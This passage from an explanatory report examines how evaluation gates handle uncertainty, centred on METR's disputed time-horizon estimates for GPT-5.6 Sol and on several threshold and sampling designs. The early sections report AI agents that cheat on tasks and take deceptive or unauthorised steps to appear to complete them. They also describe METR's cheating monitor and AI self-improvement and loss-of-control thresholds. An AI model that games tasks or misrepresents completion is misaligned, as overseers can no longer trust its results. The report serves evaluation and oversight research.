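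A hypothetical example shows why the rule for counting cheating has such a large effect. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which 40 succeed honestly, 40 fail and 20 involve cheating. The success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are excluded and 60% if cheating counts as success. With a slope of 0.6, the corresponding horizons are about 8, 16 and 31 hours. If the cheating is concentrated in the longest tasks, counting it as success also flattens the curve, which then crosses 50% at an even longer task length.

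Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating. Marking a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, although it may have cheated only because that was easier. Marking it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Discarding it assumes that the remaining attempts are representative. They may well not be, because agents seem to cheat more on hard tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents at several companies that routinely took deceptive or unauthorised steps to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. If Sol did the same, the remaining attempts are too favourable a sample, and 71 hours is probably too high.

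Counting doubtful runs as failures is the lenient assumption for Sol, because a low score clears the model. A safety reviewer who wanted the worst case would count the runs in which Sol cheated as successes. The IDx-DR trial had a similar problem with missing results, but the harshest assumption there was to count every unknown result as an error.

The same choice had mattered far less seven months earlier. In a November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR confirmed cheating in only 14 of 385 runs (about 4%). Counting those runs as successes raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, which METR concluded did not affect its assessment. Codex-Max's horizon was also in a range where METR had many more tasks.

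The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on how reliably METR detects cheating, since an undetected cheat still counts as a success. In the Codex-Max evaluation, METR's automated monitor caught 95% of known examples of cheating from other models, and people then reviewed the runs it flagged. METR adds that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different horizon even under the same rule for scoring cheats.

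### Too few long tasks

In its January release notes for the current test suite, METR (2026) counted 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those 31 and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Two of the three estimates for Sol are above that limit, as is much of the interval around the third.

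To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. A model that solves most of the long tasks leaves little evidence of where its success rate falls below half. Some resamples will, by chance, leave out most of the tasks the model failed. The curve fitted to those resamples barely falls within the range of the tasks and crosses 50% at hundreds or thousands of hours. Discarding Sol's cheating attempts had a similar effect on the original data because it left no results for several informative long tasks. This is how a suite with no task over 30 hours can produce an upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

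Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was similarly difficult to estimate, even before cheating became the main concern. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.4 times the lower end.

Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper limit for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. But the new suite also changed the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes most of the change to the different tasks and to random variation between runs.

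### A sweep of modelling choices

In the March study, METR changed one analysis choice at a time and recalculated the horizons. This works like a perturbation sweep, except that it varies the method of analysis instead of the scores.

| Choice changed | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Removing an unintended penalty on steep curves | Down by up to 20% |
| Using a different curve shape or fitting method | Down by up to 35% |
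| Using only private tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but Opus 4.6 down by 40% |
| Capping human task times at 8 hours | Down by 10–15% |
| Correcting for noise in human task times | Down by about 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Dropping the family weights or the shortest tasks | Changes of less than 10% |

The first row is the correction of a mistake in METR's fitting procedure, which subtracted β² from the measure of how well a curve fitted the data and so favoured flatter curves. Removing this penalty shortened the horizons of recent models, because most of the evidence on a strong model comes from tasks shorter than its horizon. For example, if a model's results fix the curve at 80% success on one-hour tasks, a slope of 0.55 gives a 50% horizon of 12.4 hours, while a slope of 0.60 gives 10.1 hours, which is 19% shorter. For weak models, most of the evidence comes from tasks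 longer than the horizon, and the fix tended to lengthen it.

In METR's analysis of curve shape, changing Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the standard formula can fit such failures only by flattening the whole curve. Because a better record can produce a shorter horizon, the two-corner shortcut does not work for a gate that uses this measure.

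METR also compared how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A version of the standard formula with one slope for all models did best, and the published figures imply that it gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over 8 hours. Several other methods, including the standard one, did almost as well, so the comparison does not establish which estimate is right.

The 40% drop for Opus 4.6 in the third row comes almost entirely from a few public tasks on which it did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at that type of task. The drop shows how much a few tasks can matter near the top of the suite.

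Noise in the human times probably exaggerates the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks recorded as longest are likely to include some whose times are too high. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true value, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more noise to the times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The corrected figures are rough because this extrapolation goes beyond the data.

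Changing several choices together also matters here. If METR corrects for noise and uses only private tasks, the standard formula gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the original figure. METR points out that reasonable alternatives generally stay within the published intervals. This is limited reassurance, because the intervals express uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite, and a different method of analysis would shift the interval along with the estimate.

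*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, an outside reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that one reasonable change to METR's method raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The change accounts for people who attempted a task and failed, whom METR leaves out when it averages human times. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time, which is how long the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error shared by all the models shifts their horizons together, so it could change whether a model crosses a fixed threshold while leaving the growth rate almost unchanged.

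The March sweep did not vary the treatment of cheating. Three months later, that choice changed Sol's estimate far more than any choice in the table had changed Opus 4.6's.

### The evidence behind METR's judgement

METR did not regard any of the three figures for Sol as a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based its belief that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on OpenAI-supplied scores from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

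This argument assumes that existing models cannot automate AI research and that Sol is not much better than they are. It doesn't require an exact horizon for Sol, but the comparison must be right, and the horizon estimate cannot establish that. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that, under the standard rule, Sol is about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Because Sol cheated unusually often, a more generous rule would probably raise its estimate more than its rivals' and could put it first.

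METR's post does not list the benchmark scores, so readers cannot check how close Sol was to other models. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review covered confidential information and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The trend gives weaker support. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January figures, which predate the March correction. In those figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 or every 89 days from 2024. Extending GPT-5's result to late June 2026 at those rates gives about 11, 20 or 45 hours. All three are well below 270 hours, but they vary widely, and extrapolation can't show whether a new model has broken the trend.

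The scale itself may also partly explain the fastest rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, which could have made their progress look faster than it was.

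### How many hours would be too many

The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes closest to giving a numerical limit. METR projected that the time horizons of OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months, and considered even 20 hours too low for catastrophic risk through automated AI research or through AI systems that maintain themselves outside human control. The report gives no higher figure at which concern should begin.

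METR defined the danger from automated research numerically, as AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast. It argued that this would require almost complete automation of engineering. If people need more than 10% of the original working time to check the AI's code, the speed-up cannot reach ten, however quickly the AI writes it. A time horizon does not measure how much checking the work needs, so METR's tenfold figure does not translate into a number of hours.

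Sol's standard estimate of 11.3 hours is below 20 hours, although its interval extends above 20. The other two estimates are well above 20 hours, which would put Sol beyond the range that METR had already judged safe but would not mean that Sol was dangerous.

Suppose a gate with a fixed threshold refuses approval to any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more. This threshold is hypothetical and not METR's.

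| Cheating attempts | Estimate | Against METR's 20-hour level | Verdict at the hypothetical 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | Below | Approve |
| Discarded | 71 hours | Above | Reject |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Above | Reject |

At any threshold between 11.3 and 270 hours, the verdict depends on the counting rule. A systematic error in the human times could also change the verdict. If the true times were 2.3 times shorter, the estimate of 71 hours would fall to 31, and the gate would approve Sol under that rule too. If the gate used the upper end of the interval instead of the estimate, the verdict would be in doubt even under the standard rule, whose interval ends at 40 hours.

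### Measurements since June

METR has since assessed research automation more directly, reporting in November 2026 on 11 weeks of work with internal data from Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure exceeds METR's tenfold level, but self-reported productivity is weak evidence, and the company's measured rate of progress had only about doubled.

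This case does have a published threshold. Anthropic set it for itself at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated overall that progress had become about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Counting only that share reduces a doubling to roughly 1.8 times, just under the threshold. As with Sol, the result depends on what the analyst counts. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders cannot test it.

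METR updated its time-horizon work on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the suite used for Sol. In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. Models that do well on long programming tasks can therefore be poor at the judgement that research requires, and a threshold in hours of programming work would miss that weakness under any counting rule.

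## Gates that withhold a verdict near the threshold

With a limit of 40 hours, METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would produce one approval and two rejections. A gate that can only approve or reject does so however uncertain the score is. Some gates include a check of each score's uncertainty and, if the result is fragile, require more evidence or send the case to a reviewer.

### Two thresholds and a cautious bound

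*EnterpriseVal*, the framework for evaluating generative AI in companies, proposes two thresholds for each metric. The outer threshold is the minimum acceptable level, given the harm a failure would do and the controls already in place. The inner threshold is the level at which the company can use the system widely without extra controls. The business owner, the model's owner and a separate risk team agree on both before anyone sees the results.

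The gate compares these thresholds with the pessimistic end of each metric's confidence interval. If high scores are good, that is the lower end.

- **Scale:** every lower end meets its inner threshold.
- **Conditional:** every lower end meets its outer threshold, but at least one misses the inner threshold. The company may use the system with extra review or a narrower scope, and sets a date for reaching the inner threshold.
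- **Reject:** at least one lower end misses its outer threshold.

If an interval spans both thresholds, the framework prescribes more sampling instead of a verdict. But its published algorithm returns "reject" with a flag that the metric is under-sampled. A committee that overlooked the flag would treat a system tested on too few samples like one that had clearly failed.

The recommended sample size is

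n ≥ z² × p(1 − p)/δ²,

where p is the expected score, δ is the gap between the two thresholds, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an expected score of 0.85 and a gap of 0.05, this gives 196 samples. The interval then extends 0.05 either side of the estimate, which makes it twice as wide as the gap. Any estimate that falls between the thresholds will have an interval that covers both, so the gate will ask for more samples. To be rated conditional, a system has to score at or above the inner threshold. About 784 samples would halve the width and prevent an interval from covering both thresholds.

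### What the trials tested

The gate is a proposal, and a pilot at a global bank tested only parts of it. Staff there defined tasks and metrics for three workflows. In one, drafting credit memos, people graded the output of Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4. They did not record sample sizes or confidence intervals, so *EnterpriseVal* applies the gate to the point estimates.

Llama 4 is rated "scale" on every metric. Gemini 2.5 is rated "conditional" because it scored exactly 80% on one metric, recall of the bank's credit-policy requirements, where the inner threshold is "above 80%". The paper calls this distinction meaningless without an interval. With about 290 graded items, the lower end of the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, would be at the outer threshold of 75%. No number of items would earn a "scale" rating at a score of 80%, because the lower end of the interval is always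 below the score.

The pilot therefore shows that bank staff can set thresholds and grade outputs against them, although they entered one pair of thresholds the wrong way round. It does not test the cautious bound or the request for more samples.

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) applied a simpler gate to real results. It tested 28 AI models on Australian clinical rules and judged the leading model by its whole 95% interval, as *RISED* does for clinical tools. If the interval contains the threshold, the rule calls for more questions. The leader, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 questions correctly (92.7%, interval 87.1% to 96.0%). The threshold was 95%, so the result was undecided. The intervals of 26 of the 28 models lie entirely below 95%, so at most two would be undecided if the rule were applied to them all.

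Epstein raised the threshold from 90% to 95% after seeing earlier results. The verdict on the leading model is undecided at either threshold. If the model kept scoring 92.7%, about 350 questions would be enough to show that it falls short of 95%, and about 475 would be enough to show that it also clears 90%. With 475 questions, the model would therefore fail only because the threshold had been raised.

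### A fixed band around the threshold

*SFGA* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to decide whether to buy data for training an AI model. Cheap measurements score the data for diversity, usefulness and repetition. The gate escalates the case if any score's interval contains its threshold, any score is within 0.05 of its threshold, or some scores pass and others fail. It also escalates if too few scores have both an adequate sample and a reasonably narrow interval.

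Escalated cases go to three language models. One argues for buying the data, one argues against, and the third decides. Tian and colleagues tested the design on 12 artificial data sets, with five runs on each.

| Strategy | Correct decisions | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 75% | 0.4 cents |
| Escalate at random, on the same budget as the gate | 82% | 1.7 cents |
| Always escalate | 83% | 2.0 cents |
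| Gate | 90% | 1.7 cents |

The gate escalated 50 of the 60 cases, probably because of how Tian and colleagues built the data. A third of the 12 data sets have a true usefulness of 0.50, which is 0.05 below the threshold. Half have about 30% near-duplicates, close to the limit of 25%, and half have low diversity, which conflicts with any passing score. Only two data sets avoid all three problems. With five runs each, they account for ten cases, the same number that the gate decided without escalation.

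Some of these escalations look unnecessary. In the test, a data set is worth buying only if it meets all three thresholds, so one clear failure is enough to reject it. The gate still escalates such a case if another score passes.

Escalation also depends on the reviewer. When Tian and colleagues swapped the order in which the two advocates spoke, the verdict changed in 52% of cases, so escalating a fragile measurement may only produce another unstable result. They also derived the correct answers from the same settings that the measurements recover, so the 90% figure does not show that approved data would train a better model.

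### One set of scores through three gates

Suppose a company checks 200 outputs of a drafting assistant against three criteria. Each criterion has a minimum of 0.80, which serves as the outer threshold, and an inner threshold of 0.85.

| Criterion | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Facts supported | 0.93 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Required points covered | 0.91 | 0.86–0.94 |
| Policy followed | 0.84 | 0.78–0.88 |

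A gate that uses only the estimates approves the assistant. The policy score prevents the other two gates from approving it. The next table keeps that score at 0.84 and varies the number of outputs checked for policy.

| Outputs checked | 95% interval | Estimate only | *EnterpriseVal* | SFGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71–0.92 | Approve | More samples | Escalate |
| 200 | 0.78–0.88 | Approve | More samples | Escalate |
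| 800 | 0.81–0.86 | Approve | Conditional | Escalate |
| 3,200 | 0.83–0.85 | Approve | Conditional | Escalate |

Under *EnterpriseVal*'s rule, the outcome changes at about 385 outputs, when the lower end of the interval reaches 0.80. Under SFGA's rule, it never changes, because 0.84 is within 0.05 of the threshold however many outputs the company checks. The 10% to 90% rule for Reddit's AI judge also uses a band that does not shrink with more runs.

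A fixed band makes sense if the score has errors that a larger sample cannot reduce, such as lenient grading. It makes less sense if sampling error is the main concern, because the company then pays for reviews of a score it already knows precisely.

Neither design removes sharp boundaries. With 200 outputs, 172 passes on the policy criterion earn a conditional rating, while 171 lead to a request for more samples. But here one output separates limited use from further testing, whereas with the estimate-only gate it can separate approval from rejection. This advantage disappears if the company follows *EnterpriseVal*'s algorithm literally and treats an under-sampled result as a rejection.

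### The mean or the upper bound

For risks, low scores are good, so the cautious choice is to use the upper end of the interval. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers check whether the mean "uplift" (the extra help an AI model gives someone attempting something dangerous) or the upper end of its confidence interval is below the threshold, depending on the study's design.

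The verdict can depend on whether the gate compares the threshold with the mean estimate or with the upper end of its interval. Suppose the threshold is 10 percentage points and a study estimates an uplift of 6, with a 95% interval from 1 to 11. The model would pass if the gate used the mean, but fail if it used the upper end. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger sample when the interval contains the threshold. In this example, about 1.6 times as many participants would bring the upper end down to 10, if the estimate stayed at 6.

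If the true uplift is exactly 10 points, a gate based on the mean approves the model about half the time, while one based on the upper end of the interval approves it about 2.5% of the time. For a catastrophic risk, the second rule is much easier to defend. Raman and colleagues also recommend setting thresholds low enough to leave a margin of safety. If a developer does both, the precautions add up. If the threshold drops from 10 to 8 and the interval still extends 5 points either side, the estimate has to be below 3 for the model to be approved.

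Some guidance still compares only the estimate with the threshold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a system is acceptable because its risk score of 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.25. If that score were the share of failed tests, the upper end of the interval would be above the threshold after 50 tests, at 0.31, but just below it after 150.

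### Delay and false rejections

Extra evidence can be expensive. Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a 10-point drop in an AI agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 a run, one check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

A gate needs more trials to reach a verdict when the failure rate is near the threshold. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 trials without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a failure rate is below 5%. The same exact method requires 77 trials if there is one failure and 105 if there are two. A value-of-information calculation, like the one for the stroke software, can help decide whether the extra evidence is worth collecting.

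A gate that responds to uncertainty only by requesting more prompts may never reach a verdict on rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with one half as high. If 520 test prompts produce no harm, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall by only 23%. If the higher rate is instead below about 1 in 70,000, and the lower is still half of it, even 100,000 prompts without harm would not halve those odds.

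Cautious bounds also reject more good systems. In the drafting example, at least 172 of 200 outputs must pass before a criterion's lower bound exceeds 0.80. An assistant with a true pass rate of 88% on each of ten independent criteria meets this requirement for any one criterion in about 84% of samples, but for all ten in only 17%. The estimate-only gate would approve it almost every time.

*EnterpriseVal* acknowledges that rejections increase with the number of metrics, and recommends gating only those linked to a material harm.

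### Testing until a pass appears

A request for more samples gives a developer another chance to pass. Suppose a system's true score is exactly at the threshold. At a single check, the lower end of its 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of exceeding the threshold. If the developer adds samples in equal batches and recalculates after each, the chance of passing at least once is about 7% over five checks and 12% over 20. With no limit on the number of checks, the system will eventually pass. Epstein's rule has this weakness because it sets no maximum number of questions and makes no correction for repeated checks.

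Starting again after each failure is worse. With five fresh samples, the chance of at least one pass is 12% under the cautious rule and about 97% under the estimate-only rule.

Trying several versions of a system has a similar effect. *ProxyGuard* (2026) simulated a search through 20 candidates, each with three requirements. A gate that used only estimates approved at least one invalid candidate in all 5,000 trials. Testing each candidate separately for statistical significance reduced this to 44% of trials, and the Holm correction, which makes the tests stricter to account for how many there are, reduced it to 1.9%. Choosing the most promising candidate and then testing it on sealed data gave a rate of 3.1%, but testing it on the same data used to choose it gave 43%.

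### Fixed plans and sequential tests

The simplest remedy is to fix the sample size in advance and calculate the verdict once. *READY or Not* (2026), which evaluates AI agents for businesses, selects its threshold on one set of cases with a margin of 0.05, then freezes it before testing on 375 other cases.

Even when a gate's rules are fixed in advance, its outcome can depend heavily on chance. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) preregistered a gate for deciding whether a testing problem was common enough to matter. It required at least 200 usable cases, an observed rate of at least 3% and a lower bound above 1%, among other conditions. The gate would pass about 48% of the time if the true rate were 3%, and 95% of the time if it were 5%.

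A developer who wants to check results along the way can plan the number of checks and divide the permitted error among them. In the drafting example, splitting the 2.5% equally over five checks raises the sample needed for a score of 0.84 to clear 0.80 from about 385 to 665. If the checks cannot be planned, the developer needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid however often someone looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version, in which the interval after n samples extends

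bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²),

either side of the estimate, and δ is the total permitted error. For δ = 0.05 and 200 samples, bₙ is 0.19, almost four times the usual 0.05. A score of 0.84 would then need about 6,800 samples to clear 0.80.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. Developers can check this bound after every session and stop testing when it is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than a standard bound designed to be checked only once. Bhardwaj reports that another sequential method reduced the number of test runs by 78%.

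A gate with a valid stopping rule can also be useful. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) tested rules for releasing an AI system's answers. Two informal rules, called Entropy and Stability, released an answer in 77% and 23% of the cases where they should have withheld it. With a 10% error limit, the sequential rule released no answers in those cases and still released 77% of the answers it should have. The published rates suggest there were only 30 cases to withhold, so the sequential rule's true error rate could still be close to 10%.

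### Pressure to report narrow intervals

When a verdict depends on the width of an interval, anyone who wants approval has a reason to narrow the interval. In the drafting example with 200 outputs, switching from a 95% interval to an 80% one raises the lower end of the policy score's interval above 0.80. The rating changes from "more samples" to "conditional" without any new evidence.

Counting related outputs as independent also narrows the interval, and is harder to notice. Suppose the 200 outputs are sentences from 20 memos, ten from each, and results within a memo have a correlation of 0.2. By the formula given earlier for correlated AI judges, each memo's ten sentences count as about 3.6 independent ones. The full sample then counts as about 71, and the interval should extend about 0.085 on either side instead of 0.05. *EnterpriseVal* addresses this by calculating intervals from whole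 documents. The company should also fix the confidence level and interval method when it sets the thresholds, because changing either afterwards can have the same effect as moving a threshold.
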